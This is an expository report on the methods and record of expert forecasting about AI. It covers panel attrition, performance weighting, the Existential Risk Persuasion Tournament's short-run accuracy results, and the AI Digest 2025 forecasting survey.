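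These correlations would probably be lower in a panel of AI experts, because researchers would vary much less in reasoning ability than the participants Merkle and colleagues recruited on Facebook for their first study. If the experts' test scores were only half as spread out, a correlation of 0.67 would shrink to about 0.41, which explains 17% of the variation in accuracy. The tests are also more informative about weak forecasters than strong ones, and they don't measure knowledge of AI. Test scores could justify modest differences in provisional weights, but not giving all the weight to one or two people.

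The analyst can gradually replace the test results with real scores. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared the two over two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. Traits measured in advance, such as intelligence, helped predict accuracy while forecasters had few past scores, but past performance became the better predictor as scores accumulated.

A simple rule for the changeover is:

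Revised weight = (10 × provisional weight + N × performance weight) ÷ (10 + N)

After N seed questions have resolved, performance weights make up N/(N + 10) of the revised weights, and provisional weights make up the rest. Suppose test results give two experts provisional weights of 60% and 40% in month three. By month nine, ten questions have resolved, and the performance weights are 90% and 10%, so the revised weights are 75% and 25%. If the performance weights stayed the same after 30 questions, the revised weights would be 82.5% and 17.5%. The 10 is a judgment about how much the provisional weights should count, and a panel whose seed questions all depend on the same few model releases should use a larger number.

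## Panel members who drop out

Once an expert has submitted forecasts, an analyst can score them without further help from the expert. If a panel answers all its seed and target questions in one sitting in December 2026, the analyst can still score and weight a member who then changes jobs and ignores every later email.

Attrition harms a study that needs the same experts again. If a panel answers five seed questions in each of four rounds, an expert who leaves after the first round has answered only five, half of Colson's minimum of ten. If experts are supposed to revise their answers after seeing their scores, those who have left can't do so, and the experts with the worst scores may be the least eager to return. Attrition does the most harm when the target questions come last, because an expert can earn a large weight and then leave before answering the questions it was meant for.

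A panel that plans to test its weights at a second meeting also has to keep its members for at least a year.

### How many people leave

Murphy and colleagues report that in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the number of experts who completed the monthly survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second, but by only 4% from the second to the third. Many of the early dropouts were probably people who tried one survey and decided against more. The later drop ranged from 1.7% among economists to 7.2% among policy experts. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters took part in the second survey.

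The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both wave 1 and wave 8, about nine months apart. That is about two-thirds of the roughly 400 who had completed at least one of the first three surveys. Some of the others may have missed wave 8 without dropping out.

The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or about $167 per survey, and pays superforecasters half as much. It also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and good written explanations. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90, so basic pay comes to roughly $227 an hour for experts and $56 for superforecasters. Superforecasters' completions still fell by only 3.5% from the second wave to the third, slightly less than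 the experts', so pay alone doesn't explain who stays.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament required more work and lost more of its experts. *Deep Analysis*, an unverified AI-written comparison of two versions of the tournament's paper, quotes an attrition rate of roughly 34% over four months, with 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finishing all four stages. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results gives drop-out rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. These figures are consistent if 89 superforecasters and 80 experts started.

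On those numbers, experts made up 47% of the people who started and 35% of those who finished. Since the experts were more worried about AI, the median among everyone still present could have fallen during the tournament even if nobody changed their mind.

The clearest figures from the US intelligence forecasting tournaments, which began in 2011, are about skipped questions. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports about 100 to 150 questions a year. Forecasters received $150 for meeting a minimum level of participation, however accurate they were, and a leaderboard showed the scores of the best 20. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) analyzed 60 events using only the 100 most active forecasters, who still skipped about 42% of the possible forecasts. Superforecasters also skipped questions, and the number who forecast an event in the tournament's second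 year varied between 17 and 34.

Participation can be even more uneven when anyone can join. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025) studied a Metaculus tournament in which participants made about ten forecasts on average, but the median participant made three.

### Whether the people who leave are different

If panel members dropped out at random, the panel's answers would become less precise but not biased. There is little evidence on whether those who leave differ in accuracy or opinion from those who stay.

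The reader who gave the tournament's drop-out rates suggested that the experts who stay may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including arguments that AI could cause human extinction. The reader reasoned that superforecasters already see themselves as people who spend long hours on forecasting, while for an expert it is a strange thing to do. This remains a guess until someone tests it, which the reader proposed doing by measuring participants' personalities.

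One participant said they stayed because they felt committed, believed in the value of forecasting, and were interested in the money. Another said they gradually did less because the work took so long. A single forecast about pandemics had taken them about 90 minutes, and teammates often took more than a week to reply, by which time the participant had forgotten the details. If workload is the main reason people leave, a panel will tend to lose its busiest members, who in AI may include the people closest to the newest systems.

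A researcher could answer part of the question with existing data. According to *Deep Analysis*, the tournament's published paper includes forecasts by people who later left and comes with a replication package, but has no formal analysis of attrition bias. Some of the short-run questions have resolved, so a researcher could compare the accuracy of first forecasts by the 58 or so people who left with that of first forecasts by the 111 who finished.

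LEAP has better evidence on who joins the panel than on who leaves. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people they invited. They also found that 8% of respondents worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. The interests that lead people to join may also keep them on the panel, but these figures can't confirm that.

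Several LEAP members decline questions on which they have inside information. An employee who skips a question about their own company's next model may be skipping the one they could answer best, in which case their score depends on questions they know less about.

### When the least accurate third leaves

Suppose a panel has three equal groups of experts, A, B and C. On every yes-or-no seed question, the experts in A give a 70% probability to the outcome that occurs, those in B give 60% and those in C give 40%. Their Brier scores are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.36. The analyst weights the groups in inverse proportion to these scores, so A gets 55% of the total weight, B 31% and C 14%. On the target question, the experts in A give a probability of 10%, those in B 20% and those in C 60%.

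| | Full panel | After C leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Performance-weighted answer to the target question | 20% | 13.6% |
| Brier score of the performance-weighted forecast on the seeds | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| Equally weighted answer to the target question | 30% | 15% |
| Brier score of the equally weighted forecast on the seeds | 0.188 | 0.123 |

After C leaves, the weighted answer falls by about a third and its score improves, even though no one has changed a forecast. A regulator who acts when the probability is above 15% would act on the full panel's answer but not on the smaller panel's. Performance weights limit the change because they gave C little influence, but they don't limit it when the best forecasters leave. If A left instead, the weighted answer would rise to 32% and its Brier score would worsen to 0.213.

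Whether the smaller panel's answer is better depends on why C scored badly. If the experts in C are poor forecasters, the panel has lost little. But if one surprise made them wrong on several seeds, the panel may have lost a group whose views on the target deserved more attention. When the experts have already answered the target question, the analyst can avoid this problem by keeping C's answers at their 14% weight.

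An analyst who compares scores between rounds could also mistake the improvement for learning. To avoid this, the analyst can compare the same people in both rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute made this kind of comparison for opinions, reporting how the 264 people who completed waves 1 and 8 had changed their forecasts of AI's impact. The comparison leaves out people who dropped out, who may have changed differently.

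### Keeping members, or needing them less

The simplest protection against dropout is to ask the most important questions first. LEAP's surveys have five or six forecasting questions, and the median expert spends about eight minutes on each. At that rate, fifteen seeds and five targets would take two hours and forty minutes, which is manageable in a workshop but long for an online survey. Questions written at the start also can't cover benchmarks or systems that appear later. A sensible compromise is to put all the targets and at least ten seeds in the first sitting and add more seeds in later rounds. If someone leaves early, their score is less reliable, but the analyst still has their answers to the targets.

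Organizers can also require members to answer every question. This prevents people from choosing only the questions that suit them, but some may leave or enter careless numbers instead. LEAP removes people who both average under 15 minutes per survey and write explanations averaging fewer than ten words. After three waves, this rule had excluded only two experts, so carelessness that obvious seems rare in a paid panel. By contrast, AI Digest's survey for 2026 makes every question optional, as the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains. This makes it easier to take part, but participants are harder to compare when they answer different questions.

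Organizers can also hold back part of the reward until the questions resolve. With $2,000 per expert, for example, they could hold back $500 until the expert completes the final round. This gives people a reason to return, although $500 may matter little to a well-paid researcher, and the organization can keep a promise to pay in three years only if it still has funding. If the organizer ties the money to accuracy instead, experts who think they have done badly have less reason to come back. Murphy and colleagues also note that large prizes for the top performers can encourage extreme forecasts. Someone who has to finish first to win may gain by taking a risk that would worsen their expected score.

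LEAP's rules for accuracy prizes are meant to avoid penalizing members who join late. Members are eligible for prizes in proportion to the share of questions they answer, and answering another question never reduces their chance of winning.

Reducing the work may help as much as raising the pay. The tournament participant who lost motivation suggested teams of three to five people instead of about a dozen mostly anonymous members, and liked the idea of having experts answer only questions in their own field. Smaller teams are easy to arrange, but letting experts specialize would leave fewer questions that everyone has answered, and the analyst needs those questions to compare the experts.

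### Scoring people who missed questions

The fairest comparison between two experts uses only the questions that both answered, but the number of shared questions can fall quickly as more experts are compared. Suppose each expert misses 42% of 60 questions at random. Two experts will share about 20 questions, since 0.58² × 60 = 20.2. Three will share about 12, and ten will probably share none. The method works for comparing pairs of experts, or for a panel with few missing answers, but not for ranking a large panel with many missing answers.

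Difficulty-adjusted scores use all the available answers without rewarding experts who skipped the hard questions. LEAP plans to adjust for difficulty when it awards prizes. But the adjustment fails if difficulty is measured by the panel's own average score and the panel is shrinking. In the example with three groups, the average expert's Brier score is 0.203 before C leaves and 0.125 afterward. The experts in B, who always score 0.16, go from better than average to worse than average. A fixed benchmark, such as a trend forecast or the average of members who answered in every round, avoids this problem.

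Difficulty adjustment also can't produce a score for someone who has answered no questions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* uses a normalized scale and sets past accuracy to zero for forecasters with no record from the previous season. If zero stands for typical performance, this treats newcomers as average until there is evidence otherwise.

An analyst can extend the idea to people with only a few answers:

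Cautious score = N × average advantage ÷ (N + 10)

N is the number of questions the expert answered, and the average advantage is how far the expert's Brier score was below the fixed comparison. An expert who answered three questions with an advantage of 0.10 gets 0.023. One who answered twenty with an advantage of 0.06 gets 0.040 and ranks higher, because the longer record is less likely to be luck. The 10 is a judgment the analyst should make in advance, as in the rule for replacing provisional weights.

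### Adjusting the weights of those who stay

Opinion pollsters often correct for nonresponse by raking, which gives more weight to members of underrepresented groups until the sample matches a target population on several characteristics at once. Murphy and colleagues raked their panel to match the makeup of their original invitation list. This reduced the share of respondents with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 12% and raised the share from leading AI laboratories from 8% to 16%, but the panel's overall results barely changed.

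An organizer could rake each later wave to match the first in the same way, but raking corrects only for characteristics the organizer has recorded. If the economists who leave are more skeptical of AI than those who stay, giving more weight to those who stay won't restore the panel's original level of skepticism.

Raking can also conflict with performance weights. If an expert from an underrepresented group scored badly, raking raises that expert's weight and performance weighting lowers it. Raking is better for estimating what AI experts as a whole believe, and performance weights are better for getting the most accurate answer.

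When an expert leaves, the analyst has to decide who gets that expert's weight. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) studied this problem in a central bank's inflation survey, in which more than 130 forecasters have taken part and many have been absent for long stretches. If two forecasters' answers are highly correlated and one leaves, the new weights should account for the correlation.

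For example, suppose three experts have equal weights. Two of them nearly always agree and both say 10% on the target question, while the third says 40%, so the combined answer is 20%. If one of the two who agree leaves and the analyst splits that expert's weight equally between the remaining two, the answer rises to 25%. If the analyst gives all of that weight to the expert who nearly always agreed with the one who left, the answer stays at 20%.

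The analyst can measure how closely experts' forecasts agree before any question resolves, but only if the experts have answered enough of the same questions. The inflation study mainly used a core panel of the forecasters who had responded most often. An AI panel with only ten seed questions would have too little data to estimate agreement precisely, so its analyst would do better to agree on a simple rule for handling dropouts before anyone leaves.

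## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: short-run accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The same people answered questions about the next few years and about the year 2100, so the results can show whether people who forecast the near future well tend to give high or low estimates of extinction risk. The institute ran the tournament partly to look for that link and partly to find out whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. In expert elicitation terms, the short-run questions were prospective seeds and the questions about extinction were targets.

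### Participants, stages and questions

The tournament had 169 participants, but published accounts differ on how many were superforecasters and how many were experts. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A post on AI timelines by Hadshar reverses these numbers, although the institute co-wrote both posts. Morris's version is almost certainly right, because it is the only one that fits the tournament's drop-out figures.

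The experts typically worked on existential risks at universities, research laboratories or think tanks. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so they were not representative of their fields.

The tournament had four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and resubmitted their forecasts. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022. Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite rewards for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

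*The Returns to Science* counts 59 questions, while the institute counts 172, probably because many questions asked for forecasts at several dates. In the questions about 2100, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
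| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction is about eight times the superforecasters'. If one group had forecast the near future much more accurately, that might have been a reason to prefer its estimate.

### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Kučinskas and colleagues scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published that September. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, AI benchmarks and other indicators of AI progress.

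Raw errors on such questions are hard to compare because some are in dollars per kilogram and others in percentage points. The report states differences in accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. The last column of the table converts these differences to percentiles, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations | Equivalent gap in percentiles |
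|---|---|---|
| Most and least accurate groups of participants | 0.18 | 57th and 50th |
| Median participant and educated members of the public | 1.82 | 50th and 3rd |
| Median of all forecasts and a typical individual | About 1 | 84th and 50th |

The gap of 0.18 between superforecasters and experts was not statistically significant, so the two groups effectively tied. The much larger gap between participants and the public shows that the scores detect large differences in skill.

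Taking the median helped because it discards extreme answers. Suppose three people give 1%, 5% and 45% to an event that doesn't happen. Their Brier scores average 0.068, mostly because of the 45% forecast, but the median forecast of 5% scores 0.0025.

Individual participants did not beat either of two mechanical forecasts, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. There was weak evidence that the median participant forecast beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat the trend forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute says these simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur.

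### The four AI results

AI was the exception, since progress was much faster than either group expected. The institute reports the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on three benchmarks and in one competition. The benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The competition was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students in which AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

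| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts did better on all four, though they too were surprised. How strongly this supports their view of AI depends on whether the outcomes were independent. If they were, the four ratios can be multiplied to give about 65, which would be strong evidence. But all four outcomes depended on the rapid improvement of language models. If they count as a single surprise, the combined ratio is closer to the typical ratio for one question, about 3.

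The experts' figures may also come from only a few AI specialists, since not every participant answered every question. Hadshar reports that only five AI specialists answered one longer-range question about advanced AI, and nine answered another. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, one or two people could have changed the experts' figures a good deal.

Sarma and colleagues review a separate contest that makes the pattern more credible. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress in this contest, and the superforecasters did so by the widest margin. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still forecast too little progress.

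### Why the groups tied overall

Experts could lead on AI and still only tie overall because the four AI results were about a tenth of the 38 questions. If each of the four is scored as a yes-or-no event, the average Brier score is about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters could make up that difference by scoring only about 0.03 better on each of the other 34 questions. The 2025 report's standardized scores work differently, but there too, small deficits on many questions can offset a large lead on a few.

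Some of the difference came from climate technology, where the superforecasters' medians were closer to the truth.

| Quantity in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

In both fields, the specialists expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The overall tie therefore depends on the mix of subjects. With twenty more questions about AI benchmarks, the experts would probably have come out ahead.

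The "domain experts" in this comparison also differ from question to question, because the institute scored experts on questions within their own field. The tie combines AI specialists who did relatively well with climate specialists who did relatively badly, so it is weak evidence that AI experts forecast AI no better than superforecasters do.

### Accuracy and estimates of extinction

The institute then tested whether participants with better short-run scores gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute also divided participants into quarters by accuracy, with about 42 people in each if everyone was included, and compared their median estimates of risk by 2100. The more accurate groups did not give consistently higher or lower estimates.

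If accurate forecasters are spread evenly across the range of opinion, weighting forecasts by these scores will leave the combined risk estimate roughly unchanged.

The result does not show that short-run skill is useless for long-range questions. The participants who were most accurate in the short run could disagree with one another about 2100 and still be the best judges of it on average. To test that, researchers would have to compare short-run scores with long-run outcomes, rather than with long-run opinions as the tournament's correlation does.

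### How large a link the test could have missed

Even as a test of opinions, it has limited power. When no real correlation exists, a sample of n people will still produce one by chance. About 95% of the time, it will fall within this distance of zero:

Margin = 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3)

The margin is 0.15 for all 169 people, 0.19 for the 111 who finished the tournament, and about 0.29 for the roughly 47 who answered the part of one AI question that drew the most responses. A real correlation of 0.10 would therefore usually go undetected even with the full sample.

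A correlation that small would make little practical difference. Suppose one standard deviation in participants' risk estimates corresponds to a factor of ten. With a correlation of 0.15, someone whose accuracy was one standard deviation better would on average give a risk estimate about 1.4 times as high (10^0.15 ≈ 1.4). By comparison, the two groups' medians for extinction caused by AI differ by a factor of eight.

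Luck in the accuracy scores is a bigger problem, because it makes real correlations look smaller. The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variation that comes from lasting differences in skill:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Scores become more reliable as the number of questions grows. If skill and luck contribute equally to differences in scores after 100 questions, roughly the number needed to tell good forecasters from lucky ones, the reliability of a score based on N independent questions is N ÷ (N + 100).

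| Questions in the score | Reliability | How a true correlation of 0.30 would appear |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 38 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.26 |

On this assumption, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.16, barely outside the margin of error for 169 people. A study of this size would detect it only about half the time. The real odds are probably worse, because many participants skipped questions and so were scored on fewer than 38.

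The risk estimates are also noisy. Morris notes that people's estimates of very small probabilities are unstable, and that people may treat a tiny risk as zero or greatly exaggerate it when asked to think about it. In a survey connected with the tournament, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, most of whom had more practice with probabilities or had already formed views on these risks. But if only 70% of the variation in participants' risk estimates reflected stable beliefs, the 0.16 would fall further, to 0.13.

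An overall correlation near zero could also result from two real correlations that cancel out. People who generally expect little to change should do well on slow-moving quantities and unlikely events, and badly on AI progress. They may also give low estimates of extinction risk. In that case, accuracy would correlate with low risk estimates on most of the 38 questions and with high estimates on the AI questions. Researchers could check this by correlating risk estimates with accuracy in each subject separately. Judging by the table, however, there are so few AI questions that even a substantial correlation would be almost undetectable.

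### Can near-term scores settle the dispute?

Some evidence from the tournament suggests that near-term scores cannot show who is right about AI risk, no matter how many questions resolve. The participants most and least concerned about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators. Karger and colleagues found that those most convinced of the danger made extreme forecasts only about the distant future. Morris points out that if both camps expect the same results in 2030, those results will not show who is right about 2100.

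As in the institute's later adversarial collaboration, much of the disagreement concerns what would happen after very capable AI arrives. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, exists. Both groups thought this likely by 2100, with medians of 75% for the superforecasters and 87% for the AI specialists. When the tournament asked superforecasters to assume that such AI would exist by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction caused by AI. Four times their original 0.38% is about 1.5%, half of the experts' 3%. Proving the superforecasters wrong about the speed of AI progress might therefore close only part of the gap.

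The opposing view is that the 38 questions were too few, and too loosely related to AI risk, to reveal a link that exists. The price of hydrogen, for example, has very little to do with whether people could control an advanced AI system. Fifty questions about AI capabilities, accidents and government responses might show a difference in accuracy between the camps that these 38 did not.

Both explanations fit the existing scores, but they call for different next steps. Asking more questions of the same kind would help if the set was too small, but if the camps agree about the near future, it would make the scores more precise without helping to settle the dispute. The agreement on 45 indicators makes the second problem look more serious. Organizers should therefore first look for questions on which the camps disagree, and then ask many of them. The AI benchmarks partly meet this standard because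 they separated experts from superforecasters, but both groups contained people with very different views on extinction.

Until such questions resolve, neither camp has good reason to claim, based on the tournament, that the better forecasters share its view. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided "limited evidence" about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

The same difficulty now affects AI forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their accuracy declines on other types. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several leading language models estimate catastrophic risks. The models' record on ordinary questions is a reason to consult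 them, but the tournament's results don't show that a forecaster with a good short-run record will estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe correctly.

### What the 2030 questions will add

The next set resolves in 2030 and includes questions about spending on computer research, employment in rich countries, the software industry's share of the US economy, global temperature, clean energy and deaths in public health emergencies.

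The question about Bostrom has a 2030 version, for which the superforecasters' median was 1% and the AI specialists' was 9%. If Bostrom has not affirmed that AGI exists by then, a forecast of 1% will have a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 9% will have 0.008, a negligible difference. If he has, the scores will be 0.98 and 0.83. The question can therefore produce a large gap only in the AI specialists' favor, and its answer depends on one person's judgment. The AI specialists' median also comes from only five people.

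Participants also forecast when a single AI system would first be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The AI specialists' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. If such a system first appears in 2030, the date will be within the specialists' range but earlier than the superforecasters'. If none has appeared by the end of 2030, neither group will have much reason to change its view, because both considered that likely.

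The direct questions about catastrophe will add even less, because the forecasts for 2030 are all close to zero. The superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.01%, and more recent expert forecasts are 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

The greatest benefit of waiting may be a second score for the same people. The institute plans to compare their accuracy on questions that resolved around 2024 with their accuracy on those that resolve in 2030 and, eventually, 2050. This would test the assumption behind performance weights, that the people who do best at two years also do best at eight. If the rankings are only weakly related even over that interval, there will be less reason to weight forecasts about 2100 by short-run scores.

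The institute can learn something before then. Morris describes a plan to show participants how the short-run questions resolved and ask them for new long-run forecasts. A superforecaster who gave 2.3% to an Olympiad gold medal might raise their estimate of extinction risk after learning the result, or might regard mathematics contests as irrelevant to it. Participants also wrote more than five million words of explanation, which researchers could search for the kinds of argument that accompany accurate forecasts. If those arguments appear more often on one side of the debate about 2100, that would be evidence about the reasoning behind the risk estimates, which accuracy scores alone do not provide.

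## A yearly survey and a monthly panel on AI progress

Only about a tenth of the tournament's first 38 results were about AI. Two newer projects focus almost entirely on it. AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public, runs a yearly survey that anyone can take. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of invited experts.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The first AI Digest survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. It had eleven questions about the end of 2025, described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). Five were about benchmarks, four were about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of particular risks, and the other two were about company revenue and public concern. Respondents could skip any question.

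The 421 respondents chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on X or in AI Digest's newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents expected it by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The results therefore show how well people who already expected fast progress could forecast one year of it, and are weaker evidence about AI researchers in general.

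Respondents could also give an 80% range for each numerical answer. The last column of the table shows how many of these ranges contained the outcome.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
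| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecasts for benchmarks were good, except on Cybench. Some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which could attract scrutiny. The starting level was also out of date. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured a score of 45%. If respondents had forecast the same 27-point rise from that figure, the median would have been 72%, and the error would have halved.

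The forecasts were worse outside the benchmarks. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. They also expected public concern to rise much more than it did. Epoch AI suggests these forecasts were worse partly because company finances and public opinion have fewer data to extrapolate from than benchmarks do.

The results on OpenAI's risk ratings were mixed.

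| OpenAI's risk rating | Change | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Annulled | – |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by always answering 50%. The question about weapons raised the average most. A model met OpenAI's threshold for a high rating if it either helped an expert develop a novel threat or gave people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known one. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely and gave too little weight to the second. In May 2025 the organizers expected to annul this question too, because OpenAI had changed its framework.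 If they had annulled it, the average would have been 0.14.

### What the 80% ranges can show

Across all seven numerical questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the ideal of 80%. The OSWorld figure probably dates from before the organizers corrected that result, so the true total may differ slightly. Only about a third of those who answered a question gave a valid range, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

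A good overall percentage doesn't mean that the individual respondents were well calibrated. Everyone forecast the same seven outcomes, so an unusual one would fall outside many people's ranges at once, as the rise in revenue did. Because the 900 ranges cover only seven outcomes, the evidence is much weaker than it looks.

An analyst who wanted to weight respondents would have to judge each person on at most seven ranges. If the questions were independent, someone with perfectly calibrated 80% ranges would still miss three or more of the seven about 15% of the time. The analyst could therefore use the survey to identify people with wildly overconfident ranges, but not to reliably distinguish good forecasters from average ones.

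### How the o3 announcement split the forecasts

Three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement had a median forecast of roughly 11% for the end of 2025, about 30 points below the eventual result of 40.7%. o3 had passed that median before 2025 began. People who answered after the announcement had a median forecast of roughly 51%, about 10 points above the result.

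The combined median of 40% looks almost perfect because early respondents forecast much too low and later ones somewhat too high. If the survey had closed in mid-December, this question would have been one of its worst misses.

The o3 announcement also complicates the ranking of individuals. The AI Futures Project, a research group that helped to run the survey, ranks the 138 people who answered before the announcement separately from the 275 who answered after it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, came 41st in the combined ranking but eighth among the early respondents. His colleague Jonas Vollmer came tenth overall and eighth among the later respondents. An analyst who weighted forecasters by the combined ranking would give Vollmer more weight partly because he answered later.

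But recent news doesn't always help. Epoch AI thinks forecasters, including the author of its own review, gave too much weight to the jump from 2% to about 25% on FrontierMath. The later respondents still had the smaller error on that benchmark, but they overshot because they assumed more such jumps would follow.

### Short-run accuracy and expectations of human-level AI

Epoch AI used the survey for a test similar to the tournament's, comparing the benchmark scores of respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those of respondents who expected it later. Higher scores are better, and individual scores on the leaderboard run from about −6 to 2.

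| Expected date of human-level AI | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 or earlier | −0.014 | +0.023 |
| After 2030 | +0.059 | +0.088 |

The people with later dates did slightly better on average, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

The AI Futures Project notes that respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, which would "naively" suggest that it is on track for 2030. But people who expected it later were at least as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it sooner, so the results support the later dates just as much.

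One reason for the near-tie is that the outcomes didn't consistently favor fast or slow forecasts. Respondents with earlier dates tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. That helped them on Cybench, where progress beat the median forecast, and hurt them on SWE-bench Verified, where progress fell short of it. The AI Futures Project's staff show the same pattern. They did particularly well on Cybench, but Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Kokotajlo and another colleague did worst on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected too much progress.

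The groups' forecasts also weren't very far apart. Half the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four-fifths of the later group expected it between 2030 and 2040. The test provides almost no evidence about people who expect it in 2070 or never.

People can also agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, who chose the survey's scoring method, had a median date of about 2031, while the researcher Ege Erdil has argued for several decades. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how far they think benchmark scores indicate progress toward human-level AI. Benchmark results can't settle a dispute between people who forecast the same scores, as with the tournament's opposing camps. Questions about revenue or the use of AI at work might settle it, because they are closer to the point in dispute.

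### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

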